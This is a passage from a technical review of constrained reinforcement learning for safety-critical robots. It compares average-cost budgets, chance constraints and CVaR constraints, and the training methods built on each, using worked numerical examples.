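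Majumdar and Pavone call this kind of repricing "cost function hacking" and warn that careless changes to the costs can produce irrational behaviour. They propose to choose the summary of the costs on principle instead. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the harm the robot might do. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They start from the assumption that all costs are in money, and argue that any sensible rule for setting the deposit should satisfy six axioms:

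- monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large;
- translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount;
- positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by the same factor, as in a change of currency, multiplies the deposit by that factor;
- subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits;
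- comonotone additivity: if the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both equals that sum;
- law invariance: robots with the same distribution of costs have the same deposit.

Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case all satisfy all six axioms. Every rule that satisfies them is a weighted mixture of CVaRs with different tail sizes, and the plain average is the CVaR of the worst 100% of episodes. The axioms therefore give no reason to reject the average as irrational. Majumdar and Pavone object to it because it is risk-neutral, which few people would want a safety-critical robot to be.

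The axioms rule out two popular alternatives. One adds the variance of the cost to its mean. Suppose four disturbances are equally likely, and one controller's costs under them are 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller has a lower cost under one disturbance and the same cost under the rest, yet it gets the worse score, 3.75 against 3.44, because its costs are more spread out.

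The other is value at risk, which is closely related to chance constraints. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, the first option has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. Value at risk at the 30% level is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so the second ranks as less risky despite its 20% chance of disaster. The average cost is 1.8 for the first and about two billion for the second. When the disaster is assigned a realistic cost, the average can reflect a danger that value at risk leaves out.

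Majumdar and Pavone also cite experiments in which people avoid gambles with unknown probabilities, which expected-utility theory does not predict. This is weak evidence against using the theory for robots, since its defenders can reply that it describes how people ought to choose. A more serious difficulty is that the theory supports a permanent penalty on harm rather than a budget. Someone who believes that every injury has a definite cost should want the robot to weigh that cost every time. Under an average-cost budget, however, the multiplier on harm can fall to zero once the average is below the limit, and the robot then has no incentive to avoid further harm until the average reaches the limit.

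Geibel and Wysotzki keep some harms separate from reward. In a chemical plant, where the reward is the plant's yield, they find it inappropriate for the same number to include the harm from an explosion when human lives are affected. They put a separate limit on the probability of an explosion. Tayal and Nambi apply a similar idea during training. Their critic estimates whether the robot can still remain safe from its current situation. If it can, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training uses only the safety signal, so extra reward cannot compensate for danger in a situation the critic flagged. The strength of the safety signal still depends on an average, because it rises and falls with the average cost per episode relative to a budget.

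*VLSA* (2025) objects more broadly to relying on reinforcement learning alone, because such training usually makes safety a soft objective and leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs. It proposes enforcing explicit constraints while the robot is running.

A limit on probability still involves trade-offs. Geibel and Wysotzki accept that error states generally cannot be ruled out, and Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. Any limit above zero allows some injuries in return for a useful robot. When the limit is binding, its multiplier measures how much reward the policy gives up for a small reduction in the probability of injury.

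A fixed penalty for each injury and a limit on the probability of injury have different effects when the task becomes more valuable. If the reward for every completed task rises tenfold, a fixed penalty may make it worth working faster and injuring more people. Under a limit, the multiplier also rises tenfold and the permitted probability of injury stays the same. That is a good reason to prefer a limit where the people who benefit from the robot are not the people it might injure. But a limit of one injury in a million gives no incentive to make a policy safer once it is below that rate, even if doing so would barely reduce the reward. A designer can correct this by keeping the limit and also subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every injury.

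## What does a chance constraint add, and how is a policy trained under one?

A chance constraint limits how often a harm may happen. Papers apply the limit $\delta$ to different events, so the same $\delta$ can mean very different levels of safety.

### Episodes, steps and totals

A joint chance constraint covers the whole episode. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, it requires

$$P(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T \text{ are all safe}) \ge 1-\delta$$

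Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) adopt this definition in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. They note that it is stricter than a per-step constraint, which only requires each state individually to be safe with probability $1-\delta$. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of being in an unsafe state at each of 500 steps, which meets a per-step limit of 0.1%. If the steps are independent, 39% of its episodes contain an unsafe state, because $1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$. If the unsafe steps all fall in the same few episodes, the figure could be as low as 0.1%. The joint constraint is the one that matters for injuries. Paternain and colleagues also allow several sets of safe states, each with its own $\delta$, so a designer could tolerate leaving a marked lane in 5% of episodes and touching a person in one in a million.

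A third version limits the probability that total cost exceeds a budget, $P(C > d) \le \delta$. Tangri and Calliess (2026) call this a value-at-risk constraint in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. If $C$ counts unsafe steps and $d = 0$, this is the joint constraint. With $d = 25$, a policy can take 25 unsafe steps in every episode and still satisfy the constraint.

### What a 1% limit lets through

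Policy B from the earlier example injures a person in 0.2% of episodes, so it passes a chance constraint that allows injury in at most $\delta = 1\%$ of episodes. Policy A, which only bumps furniture, also passes. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.1% rejects B and still accepts A, whereas the shared average budget could not distinguish them. A designer who picks 1% because it is easy to test accepts injury in up to one of every hundred episodes.

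If the constraint applies to total cost, the result also depends on the threshold $d$. With $d = 2.3$ and $\delta = 1\%$, both policies pass. With $d = 1$, policy A, which bumps chairs, fails because its cost is 2 every time, while policy B, which injures people, still passes.

A chance constraint does not distinguish between levels of severity beyond the threshold, so a bruise and a death still count equally if both are classed as the same harm. Similarly, once the robot has touched a person, the episode already counts as unsafe under the joint constraint, which then provides no incentive to pull back rather than press harder. A designer could add a second, tighter limit on high contact force.

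Even so, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, judge a joint constraint better suited to safety-critical tasks than an average budget, because an average budget allows a violation in every episode as long as the violations are small enough. Ideally they would keep every possible episode safe, but they consider that too ambitious and instead require safety with high probability.

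### Why harmless episodes carry so little information

To reduce the probability of harm, a training algorithm has to estimate how that probability changes when the policy network's parameters $\theta$ change slightly. The harm indicator $I$ equals 1 if the episode contains the harm and 0 otherwise. It depends on the whole episode, including physics that nobody has written down as a formula, so the algorithm cannot differentiate it directly.

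The likelihood-ratio identity gets around this. The probability of a particular episode is a product of the probability of the starting state, the probability that the policy chooses each action, and the probability that the world responds as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the unknown physics drops out when the sum is differentiated, leaving

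$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, I \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of choosing action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The sum is the change in the parameters that would make the episode's actions more likely. The algorithm runs $N$ episodes, takes this sum from each harmful one, divides the total by $N$ and moves the parameters the opposite way. The formula counts every action in a harmful episode equally, including those that had nothing to do with the accident.

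A harmless episode has $I = 0$ and contributes nothing to the estimated gradient. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, policy B has two injuries on average, but about 14% of such batches have none. In those batches the estimated gradient is exactly zero, as it would be for a perfectly safe policy. Engineers often subtract a baseline from $I$, which leaves the average gradient unchanged and can reduce the noise. Harmless episodes then contribute a little, but when harm is rare, most of the noise comes from the few harmful episodes, and the baseline does not remove it.

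Tangri and Calliess measure the problem by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Under their assumptions, it grows in proportion to $1/(pN)$ for both the harm probability and its gradient. With policy B's injury probability and 1,000 episodes, the relative variance is about 0.5, so the typical error is about 70% of the true value. As training lowers $p$, the estimates get worse, because each halving of $p$ doubles the relative variance.

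### Replacing the probability with a sum

In 2019 Paternain and colleagues saw no straightforward way to optimise a policy against the joint probability, so they instead required the probability of being safe, averaged over the $T+1$ steps, to be at least $1 - \delta/(T+1)$. This is equivalent to requiring that the expected number of unsafe steps per episode be at most $\delta$, which also keeps the fraction of harmful episodes within $\delta$.

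This is an ordinary CMDP budget, so the usual multiplier method, a primal-dual algorithm, can enforce it. Paternain and colleagues prove that if the policy network is flexible enough, optimizing with the right multiplier gives essentially the same best reward as imposing the constraint directly, even though the problem is not convex. They tested the approach on a simulated navigation task, where it adapted the policy to different environments and safety levels.

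Paternain and colleagues guarantee that some policy can meet this stricter constraint by assuming that a policy exists with a joint risk of only $\delta/(T+1)$. For 500 steps and a 10% limit, that means one unsafe episode in 5,000. The assumption allows for the worst case, in which every step of a bad episode is unsafe. If each bad episode had only one unsafe step, a policy with a 10% risk would meet the constraint.

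Chen and colleagues returned to the probability itself. Their earlier work gave what they believe was the first explicit gradient for the joint constraint, and their 2023 paper adds a version with a critic that has lower variance. They also compare the best reward under the two formulations:

$$0 \le R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{sum}} \le \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the best multiplier for the sum. If $\lambda$ is 50 and $\delta$ is 0.1, constraining the probability directly can gain at most about 5 units of reward. If $\lambda$ stayed at 50 with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the gain would be at most 0.00005. The multiplier tends to rise as a constraint tightens, so we can't conclude from the formula that the gain vanishes, but at $\delta = 0$ the two problems are identical. For harms that must almost never happen, constraining the probability directly may gain little reward.

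The sum attaches the cost to the step where the harm occurs, which gives a critic a more specific signal. Harmful episodes are still scarce, though, and a harmless episode has no unsafe steps to learn from.

### Checking each update before making it

A multiplier rises only after the policy has violated its constraint, so a policy in training can drift over the limit and back. Mestres and colleagues use a method called robust safe gradient flow (RSGF), which checks each update in advance. Let $V = P(\text{harm}) - \delta$, which is positive when the policy violates the constraint, and let $g$ be its gradient. Ordinary training proposes a change in the parameters. RSGF finds the change $\xi$ closest to the proposal that satisfies

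$$\alpha V + g^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0$$

The designer chooses the positive settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the tail size in CVaR. The term $g^{\top}\xi$ is the predicted change in $V$. If the policy is safe, $V$ is negative and the update may raise it part of the way to zero, but the update has to reduce $V$ if the policy is unsafe. The last term restricts large changes, for which the prediction is less reliable. The permitted changes form a ball in parameter space, so a simple formula gives the nearest permitted change. If no change satisfies the condition, the algorithm moves directly towards lower $V$.

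The parameters then move by $h\xi$, where $h$ is the step size. If the values are exact and $h$ is small enough, a safe policy loses at most a fraction $\alpha h$ of its slack in one update. In the drone experiment below, $\alpha h$ was 0.015.

In practice the algorithm has to estimate $V$ and $g$ from rollouts. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts safe then exceeds the limit by at most a certain margin for a chosen number of updates, while a policy that starts unsafe has its violation shrink towards that margin. Part of the margin is sampling error, which falls with more rollouts. The rest comes from bias in the estimates, which more rollouts do not remove. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit by the margin. A margin of 0.01 would turn a 10% limit into 9%, but a limit of one in a million can't be tightened this way because it is smaller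 than the margin.

### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and the Crazyflie, a small drone. They computed each update with PPO and, if it failed the check, used an RSGF update instead.

| Task | Condition for a safe state | $\delta$ | Parallel simulations | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squatting | Base of the body at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 | 4,096 | 590 million |
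| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 | 4,096 | 790 million |
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, centre of pressure within the support area of the feet | 0.1 | 2,048 | 520 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 0.05 | 8,192 | 790 million |

These 5% and 10% limits are much looser than "almost never", and most of the violations would harm nobody. A full humanoid episode lasts 10 seconds, or 500 steps, so the squatting policy trained on the equivalent of about 1.2 million full episodes.

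In walking, the RSGF policy had substantially fewer violations than plain PPO and eventually earned comparable rewards. In squatting and crawling, it respected the height limits, while plain PPO did not. For squatting, Mestres and colleagues also compared it with two standard methods for average-cost budgets. It was safer and performed better than constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps each new policy close to the last one, and it was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier at very similar performance. The drone had to reach a hover target that changed every five seconds while some obstacles flew towards it. The RSGF policy's violation rate stayed low throughout training, and its task return was comparable to plain PPO's.

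The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. Mestres and colleagues don't report how many hardware trials they ran, so the demonstrations don't provide a violation rate to compare with $\delta$.

They acknowledge that these experiments depart from their theory. They used fewer rollouts than the theorem requires and did not meet its step-size condition. Their analysis has no tight bounds on the biases that PPO and the learned critics introduce, and it does not directly cover a height limit that changes during training, as the one for crawling did.

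The constraint in the experiments also differed from a chance constraint. It replaced the all-or-nothing indicator with a summed cost, to which an unsafe step adds almost 1 and from which a safe step subtracts a small amount that grows with distance from danger. With $\delta = 0.1$, the discounted guarantee of about $30\delta$ is an upper bound of 3 on a probability, so it rules out nothing. Each squatting update used segments of only 24 steps, about half a second, and summed costs only to the end of the segment.

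The settings for the humanoid also make the theoretical rate of improvement very slow. With $\alpha h$ at $10^{-5}$, the formula would still allow 94% of any initial violation after the roughly 6,000 updates in squatting training. The robots did much better than the formula guarantees. The experiments are good evidence that checking updates in advance produces safer policies, but they do not show that the method can enforce a stated probability of harm.

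### Canary and Cantelli's bound

Tangri and Calliess avoid the harm indicator altogether. Their method, Canary, limits the mean and standard deviation of the episode cost, which it can estimate from every episode with a non-zero cost. If $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\mu < d$, Cantelli's inequality says

$$P(C > d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ and rearranging gives

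$$\mu + \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\;\sigma \le d$$

Any policy that meets this condition also meets the chance constraint. The bound holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so its factor on $\sigma$ must be large enough for the worst one. The table compares this factor with the one that would be enough if costs were normally distributed (bell-shaped).

| $\delta$ | Cantelli factor | Normal factor |
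|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | 4.8 |

Unlike a plain chance constraint, Cantelli's condition depends on the severity of harm. Policy B has a mean cost of 2 and a standard deviation of about 45, because each injury has a cost of 1,000. At $\delta = 0.01$ the left-hand side is nearly 450, far above a limit of 2.3, so Policy B fails the condition even though it satisfies the 1% chance constraint. Policy A's cost does not vary, so it passes at any $\delta$.

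With very small $\delta$ the condition becomes extreme. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$, a robot that averages two bumps per episode needs a standard deviation of no more than 0.0003 to stay under 2.3. For a policy whose only harm costs $M$ and occurs with a small probability $p$, the condition works out at roughly

$$p \le \delta\left(\frac{d}{M}\right)^2$$

An injury assigned a cost of 1,000 could then occur in at most about one episode in 190 billion, although the chance constraint allows one in a million.

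To train under the condition, Canary needs step costs that add up to the square of the episode cost. If the running total is $y$, a further cost $c$ adds $c^2 + 2yc$ to the square. Three bumps that cost 1 each therefore add 1, 3 and 5, for a total of 9. Because a bump adds more when the running total is already high, Canary includes that total in the state, where the policy and critic can use it. Like CPO, Canary keeps each new policy close to the last one.

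Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with CPO trained on the harm indicator and with PPO without any constraint, using $\delta = 0.02$ and 30 training runs per method. They used three environments. In EcoAnt, a simulated four-legged robot runs forwards on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target among hazards. IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. The figures are averages over the second half of training.

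| Task | Episodes over the limit, Canary | Episodes over the limit, indicator | Reward, Canary | Reward, indicator | Reward, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% | 3.0% | 81 | 203 | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% | 6.0% | 4.0 | 12.1 | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% | 4.1% | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Canary met the 2% limit in 82 of its 90 runs, while the indicator method met it in only two. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, the constraint reduced Canary's reward to about 6% of the unconstrained reward.

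Those two tasks had a safety margin because the bound is loose. At $\delta = 0.02$ the limit should be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, but the median distance was 6.1 in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. Every run in both tasks violated Canary's condition at the end, yet most still met the 2% limit. A normal distribution would have been a poor substitute for the bound, because at those distances it underestimates the actual rates by factors of about two million in EcoAnt and 30,000 in PointGoal.

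Tangri and Calliess also derive a limit on how badly an update can violate Canary's condition during training. It leaves out estimation error and grows without bound as the discount factor approaches 1. They run their experiments with undiscounted costs, so the limit gives no protection in those experiments.

Rare injuries pose a more basic problem for the method, because its advantage depends on most episodes having some cost, as they do when a robot uses battery power at every step. Policy B has no cost in 499 episodes out of 500, so Canary would have as few informative episodes as the indicator method. In about 82% of batches of 100 episodes, policy B injures nobody, so its estimated mean and standard deviation are both zero and it appears to meet Cantelli's condition for any $\delta$.

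## What does CVaR add, and how is a policy trained under it?

A chance constraint limits how often an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the costs of the worst episodes, so it rises when accidents become more serious, even if they are no more frequent.

### The average of the worst episodes

Imagine lining up all the episodes that a policy could produce, from the cheapest to the costliest. The quantile function $q(u)$ is the cost of the episode a fraction $u$ of the way along the line. CVaR is the average of $q$ over the last fraction $\alpha$:

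$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du$$

For policy B, which injures a person in one episode in 500 at a cost of 1,000, $q$ is 0 up to $u = 0.998$ and 1,000 after that. The area under the curve is $0.002 \times 1{,}000 = 2$. Dividing this area by $\alpha$ gives a CVaR of 20 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 200 at $\alpha = 0.01$. At $\alpha = 0.001$, every episode in the tail contains an injury, so CVaR is 1,000. Policy A, which bumps furniture twice in every episode, has a CVaR of 2 at any $\alpha$. At all three tail sizes, policy A stays within a CVaR budget of 2.3 and policy B exceeds it.

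Many papers also describe CVaR as the mean cost of episodes at or above the value at risk (VaR). *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) gives both definitions as equivalent, which is true when costs vary continuously, but Policy B's costs do not. Its VaR for the worst 10% is 0, and every episode costs at least 0, so the VaR definition averages all episodes and gives 2 instead of 20.

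### Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula

Training algorithms usually rely on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, which replaces the integral with a search for one number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\right\}$$

Here $(C-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the episode cost exceeds $\nu$, or zero if it doesn't. Raising $\nu$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by $P(C>\nu)/\alpha$ times that amount. The two effects cancel when a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes cost more than $\nu$, so the best $\nu$ is the VaR. The formula then adds the average excess among the worst episodes to the VaR, which gives the average cost of those episodes.

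For policy B at $\alpha = 0.1$, the expression in braces is $20 + 0.98\nu$ for any $\nu$ between 0 and 1,000. Its lowest value is again 20, at $\nu = 0$. Any other $\nu$ gives a larger value, so a poor guess at the VaR makes the constraint stricter, provided the expectation is accurate.

The formula also shows that CVaR is convex in the costs. The excess $(C-\nu)^+$ is convex in $C$ and $\nu$ together, and averaging it and then minimising over $\nu$ both preserve convexity. The CVaR of a weighted average of two costs is therefore never higher than the same weighted average of their CVaRs, which is not always true of VaR. Training is still not a convex problem, because episode costs depend on the policy network's parameters in a complicated way.

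CVaR also bounds VaR from above, since the average cost of the worst episodes cannot be lower than the lowest cost among them. If $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01}(C) \le d$, at most 1% of episodes have a cost above $d$, so the policy also meets the corresponding chance constraint.

The method in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) starts from another equivalent definition of CVaR, the highest average cost over a set of altered probabilities. These can make any episode more likely by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst choice of probabilities raises policy B's injury rate from 0.2% to 2% and its average cost from 2 to 20. An accident with zero probability under the original model still has zero probability after the change.

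### When CVaR is only a smaller average budget

Suppose a policy can do only one kind of harm, which costs $M$ and happens in a fraction $p$ of episodes, with $p \le \alpha$. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes then contains all the harmful ones, and the rest of that tail costs nothing. The area under the quantile curve is $pM$, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{pM}{\alpha} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

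A CVaR budget of $d$ is therefore the same constraint as an average budget of $\alpha d$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a CVaR budget of 2.3 and an average budget of 0.23 both allow exactly the policies that injure someone in at most 0.023% of episodes. If $p$ is larger than $\alpha$, CVaR equals $M$, and the policy fails both constraints as long as $M$ is above $d$.

CVaR can even be worse than an average budget for training in this case. Suppose a policy starts out injuring someone in 1% of episodes and the constraint uses $\alpha = 0.001$. Every episode in the tail contains an injury, so CVaR is 1,000. If the injury rate halves, CVaR is still 1,000, and the exact gradient is zero. The average cost does fall, so an average budget would still push training toward fewer injuries.

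CVaR equals $\mathbb{E}[C]/\alpha$ whenever the fraction of episodes with any cost is no larger than $\alpha$, even if some accidents are more severe than others, because the tail then contains the entire cost. Suppose two robots each hit something in 10% of episodes. One has a cost of 10 each time. The other has a cost of 1 in 9% of episodes and 91 in the remaining 1%. Both have an average cost of 1, and both have a CVaR of 10 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Their CVaRs differ only at a smaller $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the first robot's CVaR is 10 and the second's is 91.

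CVaR is more useful when many episodes incur some cost and a few incur far more, as when FLaRe's robot got stuck and kept colliding. A limit on the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes applies directly to those few, and it allows more light bumps than an overall average budget strict enough to give the same guarantee. For non-negative costs, an average budget of $d$ guarantees only that CVaR is at most $d/\alpha$, a bound that Keswani and colleagues use to argue for constraining CVaR directly.

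When different harms share a CVaR budget, reducing one can still make room for more of another, as it can under a budget on average cost. A separate injury budwould prevent this for injuries, but it would cover a single rare harm, for which CVaR is only a rescaled average.

### Learning from whole episodes

Chow and colleagues train a policy under a CVaR constraint by putting Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula into the Lagrangian. Written in terms of reward, the algorithm maximises

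$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\left(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big] - d\right)$$

Each round runs a batch of episodes and makes three adjustments:

- $\nu$ rises if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes cost at least $\nu$, and falls if fewer do;
- the policy changes to pursue reward and to make episodes above $\nu$ less likely, with more weight on those that exceed it by more;
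- $\lambda$ rises if the estimated CVaR is over budget and falls if it is under.

The algorithm adjusts the threshold $\nu$ fastest, the policy more slowly, and the cost weight $\lambda$ slowest, so that each can settle while the slower ones barely change. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy as the number of rounds grows without limit. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, episodes of bounded length, and step sizes that shrink at suitable rates. Their experiments covered an optimal stopping problem and online advertising, not robots.

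*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) objects that this approach does not establish a meaningful relation between the original constrained problem and its Lagrangian version. The objection seems too strong as worded, because Chow and colleagues show that a local saddle point of the Lagrangian gives a locally optimal constrained policy. But their result doesn't establish how far such a policy may be from the best one.

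Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derive a gradient for CVaR itself. Their formula is for rewards, where the worst outcomes are the lowest. For costs it becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(C-\nu)^+ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad \nu = \mathrm{VaR}$$

To estimate the CVaR gradient, the algorithm runs $N$ episodes, sorts them by cost, and takes the lowest cost among the worst $\alpha N$ as the VaR. It then weights each episode in that tail by how far its cost exceeds the VaR. In ordinary policy-gradient training, engineers may subtract any constant from the episode cost. Here the constant has to be the VaR, because changing the policy also changes which episodes belong to the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large without subtracting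 the VaR.

The estimate is biased because the sorted sample gives only an approximate VaR, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Variance is a bigger problem, since only about $\alpha N$ episodes contribute. For policy B at $\alpha = 0.1$, the VaR is 0 and the exact gradient is ten times the gradient of average cost. Multiplying by ten adds no information about injuries, and a batch with no injuries still gives an estimate of zero.

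Tamar and colleagues tested the method on the video game Tetris, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 games per update, so each update was based on about the 50 worst games. They gave a disproportionately high score for clearing several lines at once, which rewards a player for leaving deep gaps and waiting for the right piece. The CVaR policy had a lower average score than a policy trained in the ordinary way, but a higher average over its worst games. It avoided deep gaps, which can earn high scores but also raise the stack towards the top of the board.

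They also tried $\alpha = 0.01$ with 200 games, which leaves about two games in the tail. Importance sampling, which draws bad outcomes more often and gives each one less weight to compensate, more than doubled the speed of learning.

### Fitting a bell curve to the cost

Methods that use a critic can learn from every step instead of waiting for whole episodes. In *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), the critic estimates the tail of the future cost. The method extends soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards some randomness in the policy's actions. In its Gaussian form, the critic predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the cost to come, and a formula for the normal distribution converts them into CVaR:

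$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \mu + \frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

The functions $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The factor on $\sigma$ is about 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 3.37 at $\alpha = 0.001$. Policy B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 44.7, so a critic that learned both perfectly would give these estimates:

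| Tail size $\alpha$ | True CVaR of policy B | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 121 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 152 |

A bell curve with this mean and standard deviation gives 48% of episodes a negative cost, which is impossible, and almost none a cost near 1,000. Its CVaR estimate is four times the true value for the worst 10% of episodes and less than a sixth of the true value for the worst 0.1%. With a budget of 200 and $\alpha = 0.001$, policy B would pass even though its true CVaR is five times the budget.

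With a tight budget, the formula is too strict instead. For an injury that costs 1,000, a true CVaR budget of 2.3 at $\alpha = 0.1$ allows about 230 injuries in a million episodes, but the Gaussian version allows fewer than two. The standard deviation for a single rare harm shrinks only with the square root of its probability $p$, so the estimate falls much more slowly than $p$. An engineer who relies on the formula may get a very cautious robot or an unsafe one, depending on the budget and the tail size.

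*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) defends the bell curve as practical, because training needs a CVaR estimate for every stored example at every update and this formula is quick to compute. The paper accepts that a normal distribution has a single peak and a light tail, but argues that the light tail is tolerable because the penalty for a collision is limited and each bell curve describes only one state and action. But policy B's cost is also limited, to 1,000, and the estimate is still badly wrong. The second argument is better, because just before a likely collision the critic may be able to predict a high mean cost, and the shape of the curve then matters less. At the start of an episode, however, the cost to come still has policy B's distribution.

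Other methods limit how far each update can move the policy. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* describes one such method, trust-region CVaR, which replaces CVaR with a differentiable upper bound and keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data. According to that paper, the bound may depend on assumptions about the cost distribution that fail in practice, and the method uses data inefficiently because it needs fresh episodes from the current policy. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, extend the trust-region approach to robots with several risk-averse constraints, such as limits on collisions and energy use.

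### Learning the quantiles

A quantile critic predicts a set of points on the quantile function, without assuming a bell curve. It learns each point with a lopsided penalty. For the 90% quantile, predicting too low is penalised nine times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is lowest when 10% of outcomes lie above the prediction. Averaging the predictions in the top fraction $\alpha$ gives an estimate of CVaR. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) added this kind of critic to WCSAC in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* and reported good risk control with it.

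Separately learned quantiles can contradict each other. For example, the predicted 95% quantile may be lower than the 90% quantile. VIA, the navigation paper's training method, prevents this by computing each quantile as the one below it plus a non-negative amount. VIA adapts CVaR-CPO, an earlier quantile method that needs fresh episodes from the current policy, so that training can also use stored experience.

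A quantile critic can still miss a rare injury. Suppose it predicts 100 evenly spaced quantiles, at 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%. Policy B's injuries begin at the 99.8% quantile, so the correct value for all 100 is zero, and the estimated CVaR is zero too. The critic would need more than 250 evenly spaced quantiles for any to fall among the injuries.

The critic used by Keswani and colleagues takes the quantile level as an input, so training can sample levels anywhere between 0 and 1. The gap between fixed levels disappears, but the network still needs examples of injuries to learn what lies near the top. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles, Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most

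$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

With a typical quantile error of 1, CVaR could be off by up to about 3 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 32 at $\alpha = 0.001$. The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the errors lie in the tail, and this case is realistic for rare harm. If a critic's training data includes none of policy B's injuries and it predicts zero everywhere, its root-mean-square error is 44.7. At $\alpha = 0.002$, its CVaR estimate is off by 1,000, which equals the bound.

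Their full method, Safe Langevin soft actor-critic, also uses several reward critics and adds random noise to their training so that they don't all settle on the same poor solution. Keswani and colleagues left this noise out of the cost critic because it made the quantile estimates unstable and led to constraint violations.

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses quantiles for the main task and estimates CVaR from a smoothed histogram of recorded violations, without a separate cost critic. It adds the CVaR estimate to the training loss as a penalty with a preset weight. This is simpler to run, but a fixed weight doesn't enforce a chosen CVaR limit. The paper's limited tests on a heavy-tailed distribution suggest that more samples may not make the smoothed estimate much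 more accurate.

### Why CVaR has no simple recursion

Critics for average cost rely on a recursion in which the expected cost from the current state equals the cost of this step plus the average expected cost from the next state. CVaR does not follow this recursion because the worst 10% of complete episodes are not made up of the worst 10% of continuations from each state.

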